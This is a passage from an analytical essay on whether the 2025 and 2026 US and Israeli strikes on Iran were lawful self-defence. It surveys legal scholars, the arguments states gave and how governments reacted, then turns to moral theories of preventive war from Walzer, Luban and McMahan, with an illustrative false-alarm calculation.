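Israel had some reason to fear that its chance to strike would pass. Many of Iran's nuclear facilities were already underground, and Iran reacted to the IAEA's finding by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, but Iran would eventually repair them. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that was Iran's main ally, was for the moment too weak to retaliate in force.

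The state of Iran's air defences and of Hezbollah made June 2025 an unusually good time to attack, but it does not show that a later attack would have failed. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, seems to have been referring to this advantage when he said that Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear sites. Military advantages between rivals are always shifting, so a state that treats a favourable moment as its last chance will fairly often conclude that it is facing one.

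Diplomacy had not clearly failed either. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel struck on the 61st, but American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again in Oman on 15 June. Before the strikes Trump said an Israeli attack would "blow it", though afterwards he said Iran had wasted its chances. The IAEA's finding also required its board to refer Iran to the Security Council. Israel's ambassador in Washington said Iran had never intended to give up its programme. He may have been right, but waiting for the meeting would have delayed Israel by two days. Only evidence that Iran was about to finish a weapon, or to move what it needed out of reach, could show that this delay was too dangerous.

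Schmitt concludes that the strikes failed the traditional test of imminence. On the last-window test, he finds a "colorable", or plausibly arguable, case on each side. He admits that Israel's case needs a "somewhat liberal" reading of each condition, which weakens it more than he allows. Relaxing one condition may be defensible when the danger is nuclear, but relaxing all three would allow a state to bomb a hostile neighbour that could soon build a weapon and might use it, which Schmitt himself calls prevention.

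### The verdict of most lawyers

Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar who published his analysis within hours of the first strikes, judged them "almost certainly illegal", Middle East Eye reports. He thought they would be unlawful even on the broadest plausible understanding of anticipatory self-defence. Al Jazeera's *Are Israel's attacks against Iran legal?* quotes a passage in which he found little evidence that Iran had irrevocably committed itself to a nuclear attack. Even if it had, he could not see how using force that day was Israel's only option. He therefore answered two of Schmitt's three questions against Israel without having to decide whether Schmitt's test is the law.

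Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American law professor whom Mekay interviewed, takes the stricter view that pre-emptive strikes always need Security Council authorisation. The Lieber Institute published both *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, which defended the campaign as a response to an imminent attack, and *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), which denied that it was lawful self-defence. Two scholars who supported Israel's legal position later acknowledged that most international lawyers had reacted very negatively.

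Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs the International Bar Association's forum on the rule of law, was more cautious, because the answer might depend on intelligence that Israel had not released. But she told Mekay that the state using force must show that the threat was imminent and publish enough to support its claim. Nolte and Randelzhofer would put much the same burden on any state that strikes first, and the mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 shows why this burden is needed.

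Governments were more divided than lawyers. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself. After the American strikes, President Macron conceded that they had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites. He approved of the result without defending the strikes' legality, so his statement does not support a new legal right.

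### Whether Israel was already under attack

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, agree with Milanovic that preventive self-defence is unlawful. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they also accept that the June 2025 strikes did not meet the imminence requirement. They had defended the campaign on another ground two days after it began, arguing in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) that Israel was already under attack and so did not have to wait for an attack to become imminent.

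After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Syria and Iraq attacked Israel in support of Hamas. Iran armed these groups and had considerable influence over their operations, though its links with Hamas were looser. Iran also struck Israel directly twice in 2024, in connection with the same war, and its leaders kept threatening to strike again. Cohen and Shany consider it artificial to treat these as separate episodes.

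The legal link between Iran and the armed groups is uncertain. Under *Nicaragua*, arming such groups is not itself an armed attack, but a state that is "substantially involved" in sufficiently grave attacks by them can commit one. Cohen and Shany argue only that Iran was substantially involved, not that it controlled the groups closely enough to be responsible for every missile they fired. The Court has never precisely defined the threshold for substantial involvement.

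Cohen and Shany also accept that a state's use of force must stay necessary and proportionate throughout a war. They reject the view, held by the late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein and some lawyers who follow him, that these limits apply only to the decision to begin fighting. But they would let a state that is already defending itself act against an escalation that is further off than it could in peacetime. Armies at war launch surprise offensives, and it would be odd if the law made the victim of an attack wait for the next one. If the danger rises sharply, as Israel believed the danger from Iran had, they think the defender may escalate its response.

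Israel's lawyers made a cruder version of the argument. On 18 June the Deputy Attorney General wrote that the campaign was part of an ongoing armed conflict and should therefore be assessed under the law of armed conflict. Haque replies that this confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. The capture of a single soldier may be enough to start an armed conflict, which triggers the rules that protect soldiers and civilians but does not entitle anyone to use force. If it did, Iran would have had as much right to bomb Israel on 12 June as Israel had to bomb Iran.

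That reply refutes the Deputy Attorney General's argument but is less effective against Cohen and Shany, who maintain that an armed *attack* was under way. They can point out that the Houthis and Hamas were still firing rockets at Israel almost daily. Haque's other objection, that self-defence must aim to stop the attack that justifies it, does apply to their argument, because Israel did not direct its campaign at the armed groups or at the routes by which Iran supplied them. Milanovic likewise could not see how occasional missiles from Hezbollah or the Houthis made it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership.

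Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran had long been at war. But he thinks bombing the nuclear programme after a relative lull changed the conflict so much that the attack needed its own justification.

The argument from an ongoing attack fits some of Israel's targets better than others. Israel accuses Iran's Revolutionary Guards of directing the armed groups, so the Guards' commanders had some connection with the attacks on Israel. The missile bases had some connection with the attacks of 2024, but the enrichment plants had no connection with any of these attacks. To justify bombing the plants, Cohen and Shany have to rely on what Iran might do later with a nuclear weapon, a danger they concede would not justify force on its own. It is also unclear when such a right would expire. According to the article in JUSTICE, Israel could lawfully have used force against Iran at any time between 7 October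 2023 and 13 June 2025.

The legality of the American strikes depends largely on the legality of Israel's. If Israel's campaign was unlawful, Iran was entitled to resist it, and no one may claim self-defence against lawful self-defence. Schmitt makes an exception for Iranian attacks on civilians, which are unlawful however the war began and which other states may help stop. Xu answers that the exception would cover shooting down missiles on their way to Israeli cities, but not bombing nuclear sites in Iran.

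### What happened to the programme and the uranium

The strikes destroyed or disabled facilities that had been under IAEA inspection. According to Xu, early American intelligence assessments suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. But Cohen and Shany wrote in 2026 that by all accounts the programme had gone backwards. By September 2025, inspectors had detected no release of radiation beyond the sites.

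The main loss from the strikes was knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks Iran had accumulated about 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Afterwards it blocked inspections at the most important sites, so the IAEA could no longer verify the material's location or condition. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some elsewhere. In September 2025 Iran and the agency announced a tentative agreement on access, but it was conditional and vague. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany had started a 30-day process to restore UN sanctions, which they offered to pause if Iran readmitted inspectors and returned to talks. Xu regards this as the lawful alternative that the June strikes had obstructed.

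These results cannot settle whether Israel acted lawfully on 13 June, because a state has to decide based on what it knows at the time. Cohen and Shany add that self-defence does not depend on success. Poland had the right to resist Germany in 1939, although it was bound to lose. But Poland was fighting off an invasion, whereas Israel justified its strikes by the future danger they would remove. If bombing only delays a programme, the attacker will face the same danger when the programme recovers, and can say once more that this is its last chance to act. By the time Israel and the United States went back to war with Iran in February 2026, inspectors had lost access, which made any such claim harder for outsiders to check.

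## The 2026 war on Iran and how states judged it

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, eight months after their first campaign. Most international lawyers who wrote about the new attack called it unlawful, including some who had defended or excused the strikes of June 2025. Many Western governments nevertheless supported it or declined to give a legal opinion.

### From the first strikes to the stalled talks

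Iranians had been protesting against their government since late December, and in January its security forces killed thousands of them. President Trump at first threatened to attack Iran to protect the protesters, according to Sharon (2026), in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*. American and Iranian officials then held three rounds of talks. The advocacy group DAWN (2026) notes that, the day before the strikes, the Omani mediator described the talks as a breakthrough.

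The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American forces and against countries not taking part, including Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, put the toll that March at nearly 2,000 dead across the region and at least 13 American service members. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

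Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum, whose main terms Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out:

- The two countries and their allies declared a permanent end to military operations and undertook not to threaten or use force against each other.
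- Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. It agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision.
- The United States undertook to end all sanctions on Iran, though AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft only waived them for the time being.
- Negotiators had 60 days, which both sides could agree to extend, to reach a final nuclear agreement.

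About two weeks later the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. The two sides agreed to stop fighting and met in Doha, but the fighting resumed in July and the United States again blockaded Iranian ports. The 60 days ran out in August without an agreement.

Mediators were still carrying messages in November. According to the Hindustan Times, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, while Iran refused to send the material abroad. Fakti.bg reports that Iran would not discuss new inspections until the IAEA's director condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. On 1 December a Qatari official said he still hoped to revive the talks after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

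By then both attackers were talking about further strikes. In late November Trump said that if the United States acted, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site, although Sky News Arabia reports that he also said Washington had seen no real activity there. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, accused Iran of developing chemical weapons and said Israel would not let it acquire them. He did not say where the programme was or how far it had got, and neither he nor Trump described an imminent Iranian attack.

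### A long pattern of Iranian attacks

The United States mainly argued that the war had never stopped. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz invoked Article 51 and called the operation the latest stage of an armed conflict that Washington had reported to the Security Council in June 2025. Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026) reports that Israel also wrote to the Council claiming self-defence.

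Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest version on 21 April, in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He reasoned in three steps:

1. Iran had attacked the United States directly and through armed groups since 1979. His examples included the bombing that killed 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983, roadside bombs that killed at least 600 Americans in Iraq, and well over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024.
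2. The fighting of June 2025 ended only in a ceasefire for negotiations. All sides kept preparing for more, so the armed conflict continued.
3. A state in a continuing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that its force is necessary and proportionate.

Rubinstein said expressly that the United States did not rely on imminence. He added that its actions would be necessary and proportionate if anyone did reassess them.

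The second step is plausible under the law governing conduct during war, but does little to justify starting one. Rubinstein borrowed his test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which considers a conflict over when the parties have stopped fighting with enough stability that a resumption is unlikely. The Red Cross uses that test to decide how long the rules protecting prisoners and civilians apply, and takes no position on who may start a war. Haque had found the same confusion between the two bodies of law in the Israeli Deputy Attorney General's argument of 2025. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), which criticizes Rubinstein, notes that Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, and that nobody would argue this made Russia's full-scale invasion lawful.

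The administration had also contradicted its own account of the facts. Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among those he had ended. The US defence secretary also said in June 2025 that the American strikes had led to "a cease-fire agreement and the end of the 12-day war", according to another Just Security article.

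For his third step, Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. But Egan had said only that a state need not reassess *imminence* before each action against an armed group it was already lawfully fighting. The critic adds that the US government said the same year that necessity and proportionality still limit the use of force during a conflict when that force affects other states' rights.

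The published defences of the war rely more on the first step. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on the law blog Lawfire, quotes two American law professors, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that Iran's attacks over several years triggered a right of self-defence that lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to continue. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, likewise treats the operation as part of an existing war. The post adds that several small attacks can together amount to an armed attack, an idea known as the accumulation of events. It also cites the long-standing American view that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defence, a view the International Court of Justice rejected in *Nicaragua*.

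The accumulation-of-events theory is respectable, and the Court has never ruled it out. It might well have justified an American response to the militia attacks of 2021 to 2024, if Iran was substantially involved in them. It is much harder to apply to February 2026, because Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since the previous June. Force used after a series of attacks has ended looks more like an armed reprisal, as the American raid on Baghdad in 1993 did. Corn and Kittrie reply that Iran could still attack again. But a hostile state nearly always keeps some capacity to attack, so on their view the right of self-defence might never expire.

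### A coming nuclear or missile threat

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, argued that Iran was building new underground sites to shield its missile and nuclear programmes from attack. According to Sharon, he said Israel would lose its chance to act if it waited. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said Iran would cross a "line of immunity" in a year or a year and a half, when it would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

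Israel's last-window argument in June 2025 had been about a nuclear weapon, whereas Rubio's was about conventional missiles that might one day protect Iran while it built one. Iran could not have launched the nuclear attack he feared until it had finished that missile arsenal, rebuilt its enrichment programme, made a bomb and decided to use it. His estimate also left at least a year for other measures, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that force was the only choice on 28 February.

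The Lawfire post defends the strikes on the grounds that imminence depends on context as well as time. It argues that nuclear weapons would do catastrophic harm, and that Iran's air defences, badly damaged in 2025, might not stay weak for long if China or Russia supplied new ones. Even when imminence is read in context, O'Meara would require an identified attack. The post's points show only how grave the danger would be and how convenient the moment was.

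The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), an Israeli defence of the war, goes further and claims that the strikes met the Caroline test because Iran had reached a "breakout capacity of zero". Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb, and a short breakout time is not evidence that the state has decided to use one. After June 2025 inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's uranium was. That uncertainty was a good reason to worry, but treating it as proof repeats the mistake American analysts made over Iraq.

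Rubinstein argued in a footnote that a state cannot be required to wait for a warhead on a missile ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to stop Iran would come before it had a nuclear weapon. Waiting is also risky in practice, because a strike on a finished arsenal could easily miss a bomb. But in a statement on Israel's 1981 raid, quoted by the critic in Just Security, the United States said that military capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. If it were, every state with nuclear weapons would give its enemies grounds to attack.

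### The defence of Israel

Helping Israel could justify the American strikes only if Israel itself had a right to use force. Rubinstein stated that Israel had asked for American help, a point missing from the American letters to the Security Council. But collective self-defence also requires an armed attack, and a request for help does not show that one occurred.

Cohen and Shany had argued in 2025 that Israel was already under attack by Iran and the groups it armed. In their Just Security article of March 2026, they doubted that this still held, because two things had changed:

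- **The fighting had largely stopped.** Ceasefires with Hezbollah in November 2024, Iran in June 2025 and Hamas in October 2025 had ended or sharply reduced hostilities on every front, even though the parties sometimes broke them.
- **The nuclear danger had receded.** The June strikes had set Iran's programme back. In 2025 the closeness of that danger had been an important part of their case that the campaign was necessary and proportionate.

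Cohen and Shany write that Israel could reply by pointing to Iran's continued threats, support for armed groups and cyber-attacks, and to its own claim that Iran was rebuilding its programmes at sites that bombs could not reach. They regard this as the best legal argument available, but think it is harder to sustain than it was in June. They had also seen no evidence that Iran had committed in the ceasefire not to rebuild its missiles. Shany told Sharon that even if Iran had accepted such a duty, Israel could not enforce it unilaterally.

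Schmitt also changed his verdict. He had found a plausibly arguable case for Israel's strikes in June 2025, but shortly before the February attack he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed. His position is consistent because his last-window test depends on the facts at the time of each strike, and the success of the first campaign had weakened the case for the second.

### Pre-empting the reply to an ally's attack

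Rubio offered a different justification on 2 March. He said the United States knew that Israel was likely to attack Iran and that Iran would immediately hit American forces in response. "We were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded," he said. On this account, the Iranian attack was imminent because Israel was about to provoke it.

The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich calls this "double preemption" in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026). Anticipatory self-defence usually requires a prediction about one government, but Rubio's version requires predicting both that Israel will attack and that Iran will then carry out its threat. Someone might still talk either government out of acting.

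Lieblich tests the idea with three people named after Israel, Iran and the United States. Isabella threatens to attack Ira, and Ira warns that if she does, he will shoot Usa. If Usa has nothing to do with either of them, she would be an innocent victim and might, at least in theory, have a right to stop Ira before he shoots, especially if Isabella's attack is justified. If the attack is not justified, it is less clear whom Usa should stop, because Isabella would be starting the chain of events.

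Suppose that Usa is helping Isabella. Lieblich argues that Usa's claim then fails, because she is contributing to the attack that will provoke the shot. Before using force against Ira, Usa must withdraw her help and use any influence she has over Isabella to dissuade her. Otherwise force is not necessary, because Usa has a peaceful way to avoid the danger. Lieblich points out that the American and Israeli governments had planned the operation together for months, and that Trump boasted of supplying the intelligence used to target Khamenei. Israel also depended heavily on American weapons.

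A state may protect its troops from retaliation for a *lawful* operation, but if Israel had a right to defend itself, the United States could join in on that ground alone and did not need Rubio's argument. If Israel had no such right, the United States was helping with an unlawful attack and could not plead self-defence against a lawful response to it.

The administration soon stopped relying on the claim. *Rubio Spurs Backlash With Latest Rationale for Attacks on Iran* reports that Trump contradicted it within hours, saying "I might have forced Israel's hand". In the same report, Waxman, the American scholar who reviewed Forcese's history of the Caroline, said the operation did not meet common interpretations of the rule on imminence. The White House (2026) told Congress on 2 March that the Iranian threat was "untenable" but did not mention an imminent attack.

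Lieblich's reasoning does not excuse everything that Iran did next. Iran told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence, and its UN mission gave the same justification for the strikes on American bases in neighbouring states, according to Eghtesad Online's *Strikes on US Bases Deemed Legitimate Self-Defense* (2026). If the American attack was unlawful, Iran could use necessary and proportionate force against the forces carrying it out. That right did not extend to states such as Oman, which had taken no part in the attack. Qatar complained repeatedly to the UN about Iranian missiles and drones. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar sends 7th identical letter to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the attacks a blatant violation of the country's sovereignty.

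### Support, refusal to judge and condemnation

UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli strikes on the first day. Governments were divided, as Cohen and Shany's survey of their first reactions shows.

| Reaction | Governments |
| --- | --- |
| Open support | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| Support for the aims, no judgement on the law | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
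| Criticism of the legality, with sympathy for the aims or blame for Iran | Belgium, France |
| Rejection of the legality, or outright condemnation | Spain, Italy, China, Russia |

The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Britain's Attorney General, Lord Hermer, concluded that his country could not take part in the initial strikes.

Several of the sympathetic governments treated the law as irrelevant. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that this was not the time to lecture allies. The Dutch foreign minister said international law was not the only framework one could apply. His Belgian counterpart conceded that the operation did not comply with the rules, but called it "justified for global security".

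These statements are poor evidence that the law has changed, because a minister who calls an operation unlawful but justified is confirming the old rule. Outright support is stronger evidence, though a government can back an ally without endorsing its legal argument. The attackers claimed self-defence rather than a new right to preventive war, and the International Court of Justice observed in *Nicaragua* that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception to that rule.

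Condemnation is not always principled either. Cohen and Shany note that some governments that condemned this attack had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many of the milder reactions may have reflected Iran's conduct more than any view of self-defence, since its government had just killed thousands of its own people and was firing at neighbours that had not attacked it.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

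Cohen and Shany consider whether the Charter's rules on force no longer matter much, but they do not think that cynicism or fear of upsetting Trump fully explains states' reactions. One of their explanations is that many governments judged the war "illegal but legitimate", meaning that it broke the law but was morally justified.

The phrase comes from an independent commission's verdict on NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which was meant to stop attacks on Kosovo Albanians and lacked Security Council authorisation. Cohen and Shany see similar reasoning in the response to strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and to West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone, which the Council approved afterwards. In 2026 governments could make a similar case by citing the massacre in January, Iran's support for armed groups and its nuclear ambitions. Sharon quotes David Wolfson, the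 British opposition's legal affairs spokesman, who argued that a legal system unable to restrain such a government would itself be immoral.

This approach has the advantage of leaving the prohibition in place, because governments can excuse one breach without giving every state a right to do the same. But they have no agreed way to decide which breaches deserve an excuse. Cohen and Shany acknowledge that a war one leader finds morally necessary will look immoral to another, and that states agreed on legal rules partly to avoid that argument.

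Kosovo is also an imperfect precedent for Iran. NATO's stated purpose was to stop ongoing violence against civilians. Trump had threatened force to protect Iranian protesters, but the White House listed the targets of 28 February as missile sites, mining capabilities, air defences and command centres, and did not link any of them to protecting protesters. The Lawfire post suggests that the killings might be an exceptional case for humanitarian intervention, but accepts that the doctrine never became an explicit legal power to use force without the Council. Even a moral argument for intervention requires showing both that the Iranian government was brutal and that bombing would protect its victims without causing unacceptable harm.

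### The right of self-preservation

Cohen and Shany's other explanation is that states may be returning to an older right of self-preservation. That right comes from natural law, the idea that some rights and duties exist independently of treaties. Writers such as the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that a state's first duty was to survive. By the nineteenth century governments were using that duty to justify preventive strikes and interventions in their neighbours' affairs. Most lawyers think the Caroline test narrowed the right and the Charter replaced it.

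Those who argue that a right of anticipatory self-defence survived the UN Charter cite paragraph 97 of the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges found that using such weapons would generally be unlawful, but they could not decide whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice turns this into a "survival doctrine" under which the Charter cannot require a state to accept annihilation.

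That is more than the opinion supports. The judges had to decide which weapons a state may use, and the passage concerns a state already acting in self-defence, not how early that right begins. In the preceding paragraph, they linked a state's right to survive to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51". Cohen and Shany make the more modest claim that the old right may have continued below the surface and reappeared in extreme cases.

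Their argument starts from a real problem, Iran's decades-long commitment to destroying Israel, which they consider unique in modern international relations. The Security Council could have done more to enforce the ban on threatening force, but it failed to remove the danger. Most lawyers say Israel must still wait until an attack is imminent, but a government that believes its country may not survive the wait is unlikely to obey. That is a good prediction of how governments behave, but it does not establish a legal right to strike first.

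The United States shares the blame with the Council. Trump had abandoned the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, so a US plea that no other remedy existed is weak. The same plea is stronger from Israel, which was not a party to the agreement. But on Cohen and Shany's own account, the nuclear threat to Israel had diminished by February 2026. Nobody has shown that Iran threatened the survival of the United States.

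Cohen and Shany do not recommend reviving the right, because any state could abuse it. Iran could have invoked it in February 2026, when it faced two nuclear-armed enemies that had bombed it the previous summer, one of which spent weeks assembling forces nearby. If fear for a state's survival were enough, Iran could have attacked those forces first, or claimed a right to build a nuclear weapon to deter them. Each side would then have a legal reason to strike first.

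## Is it ever right to strike before a threat is imminent?

Governments that called the 2026 war on Iran unlawful but justified were making a moral claim of a kind philosophers had debated for decades. A preventive strike might be right even if it is illegal, or wrong even if the Security Council has authorised it. Much of the debate is about what would happen if states allowed one another to strike early, and whether the people killed in such strikes have done anything to lose their right not to be killed.

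### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

The American political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), lets a state strike earlier than Daniel Webster did, but he stops short of preventive war. A state may use force first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

- Another state shows a manifest intent to injure it.
- That state is preparing actively enough to make the intent a real danger.
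- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

All three concern the present. Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist, had looked for past signs of greed and ambition, growing power, and a refusal to give guarantees for the future. Walzer wants current signs and actual preparation for war. He does not count boasts, insults or the military build-up of an ordinary arms race as threats in themselves, although frightened governments often cite them. The exception is a build-up that breaks a limit the states have formally or tacitly agreed on.

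Walzer also rejects wars to preserve a balance of power. SuperSummary's study guide to *Just and Unjust Wars* sets out the two premises behind such wars: that a balance among states preserves their liberty, and that a state loses less by fighting early, before the balance tips too far, than by fighting late. Walzer's main objection holds even if both premises are true. A rising power's soldiers may only be drilling, and if we attack them, "it will always be a charge against us" that they were engaged in legitimate activities.

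Walzer thinks Israel met his test in 1967, although he doubts that Egypt meant to start the war, so he clearly doesn't require an attack to be imminent. He takes this view because states have no police to call. He compares a threatened state to a man in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will kill him, and says the man may surely attack his enemy first, by surprise.

For weapons programmes, this test is stricter than the last-window reading, because a last chance to destroy a reactor satisfies at most the third part of the test. Syria's secret reactor broke an agreed limit, so Walzer could have treated it as more than an ordinary arms race, but Israel would still have needed evidence that Syria intended to attack. The test is also vague. Walzer admits that words like "seriously" leave a lot to human judgement, and the government making that judgement will usually already fear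 its rival.

### Luban's rule and its exception

The American philosopher David Luban does not think that the ban on striking first rests on rights of the kind Walzer describes. He defends it by its consequences in *Preventive War*, an article of 2004 whose central sections appeared in Russian as Luban (2016). His argument has four steps:

1. We should judge a rule about force by what happens when states generally follow it, not by how it works out in one case.
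2. A rule against using force first prevents wars. That is its real justification, rather than the protection of state sovereignty.
3. A rule that let any state attack a danger still taking shape would make wars too frequent and too routine.
4. A narrower rule, which allowed preventive war only against serious threats from rogue states, would be acceptable under certain conditions.

The third step does not assume that states are wicked, because the rule itself gives them reasons to attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, citing Luban, explains how in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*. If India and Pakistan each accept a right to strike at future threats, each has to fear that the other will use it, and each gains by going first, even if neither wanted a war before the rule existed.

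Luban also limits which threats can justify an attack, to keep the number of wars down. In his view, a state may not attack to protect its economic interest in a higher standard of living, or because of a danger whose seriousness does not come from the target's deliberate acts.

The exception for rogue states faces an obvious objection. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan notes that the Bush administration relied mainly on the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and made bellicose threats. Critics replied that all three were true of the United States. According to McMahan, Luban answers this kind of objection by arguing that a moral rule has to apply to all people alike because we presume they are equal, but that it is less obvious we should presume the same of states.

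That is a fair point about a violent dictatorship and a peaceful democracy, but it leaves open who should decide which states count as rogues. McMahan observes that most people in most countries think the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. Shue (2005) reads Luban as largely defending the Bush policy and asks whether that policy makes the world safer or more dangerous for the United States. A government that knows it is counted as a rogue has good reason to build its weapons faster and hide them, as Iraq's did after 1981.

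The lawyers Posner and Sykes (2004) use a formal model to reach a similar exception in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*. They conclude that self-defence may, under certain conditions, properly extend to earlier strikes on rogue states. Whether such strikes would do more good than harm depends partly on how often governments are right when they suspect a threat.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

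The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that governments suspect 1,000 foreign projects and that 10 per cent of them would lead to an attack. Intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of the real threats, but also 20 per cent of the harmless projects.

| | Real threats | Harmless projects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
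| All suspects | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged projects are real threats, so if governments struck every flagged project, 180 of the strikes would hit harmless ones. Although the agencies in this example catch nine real threats in ten, harmless projects outnumber real threats by nine to one, so even a modest error rate in judging harmless projects produces many false alarms.

The share of flagged projects that are real is

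*bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)*

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all suspects that are real threats), *d* is the share of real threats that the agencies flag, and *f* is the share of harmless projects that they flag. With *d* at 90 per cent and *f* at 20 per cent, the answer moves a long way with the base rate.

| Base rate | Flagged projects that are real | False alarms per real threat struck |
| --- | --- | --- |
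| 1% | 4% | 22 |
| 5% | 19% | about 4 |
| 10% | 33% | 2 |
| 25% | 60% | about 0.7 |
| 50% | 82% | about 0.2 |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only once the base rate passes about 18 per cent. The choice of base rate therefore matters a great deal, and governments rarely have good evidence for it. A government that has feuded with its neighbour for forty years will probably start with a high figure. Its ministers may then be persuaded by a satellite photograph that leaves outsiders unconvinced, even if both reason well.

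Better intelligence helps, but the improvement needed is large. For nine in ten flagged projects to be real threats at a base rate of 10 per cent, the agencies would have to cut the share of harmless projects they flag from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent, and still catch 90 per cent of the real threats. A second check is more practical. If another agency with the same accuracy examined the 270 flagged projects, it would flag 81 of the real threats and 36 of the harmless projects, so 69 per cent of the projects flagged twice would be real threats. This works only if the two agencies make their mistakes independently. If both treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, as American analysts did with Iraq, the second check adds very little.

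The calculation also shows how much harm an attack must do for a strike to be worthwhile. If one flagged project in three is a real threat and every strike succeeds, the attack must do more than three times as much harm as the strike. If only half the strikes succeed, it must do more than six times as much. At a base rate of 1 per cent, it must do more than 23 times as much even if every strike succeeds. These figures are too low because they leave out retaliation and the chance that diplomacy would have removed the threat anyway.

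Someone who fears a nuclear attack can reply that even a small chance of one justifies bombing, because a nuclear attack would be thousands of times worse than an air raid. I don't think the arithmetic alone can refute that, but it does mean that anyone who defends this policy must accept a great many strikes on people who would never have attacked anyone.

### Who has lost the right not to be killed?

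McMahan argues that such a strike could be unjust to its victims even if it saved lives on balance. Preventive war involves intentional killing, and his essay on liability considers four possible justifications for that: desert, consent, liability and necessity. Only the last two remain possible, because nobody deserves to die for an attack that has not happened, and soldiers training at home have not consented to a surprise raid.

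- **Liability.** A person who is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm loses his right not to be attacked, if the attack is necessary and proportionate. Killing him does not wrong him.
- **Necessity.** The killing prevents a much greater evil. The victim keeps his right, so the killing wrongs him even if it is justified, and he or his family are owed compensation.

Whether the people killed are liable affects how many lives a strike must save. You may kill several murderous attackers to protect one victim, but to kill people who are not liable as a means of saving others, you must save substantially more people than you kill. A preventive war is certain to kill people, while the harm it is meant to avert may never come, so McMahan thinks a necessity justification would normally require a danger of near-apocalyptic size.

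The objection to preventive war rests on the premise that a person becomes liable to be killed only through something he has done. A preventive war mainly kills soldiers whose country is not attacking anyone and who seem to have done nothing wrong. They are therefore not liable, so only necessity could justify killing them, and it very rarely will.

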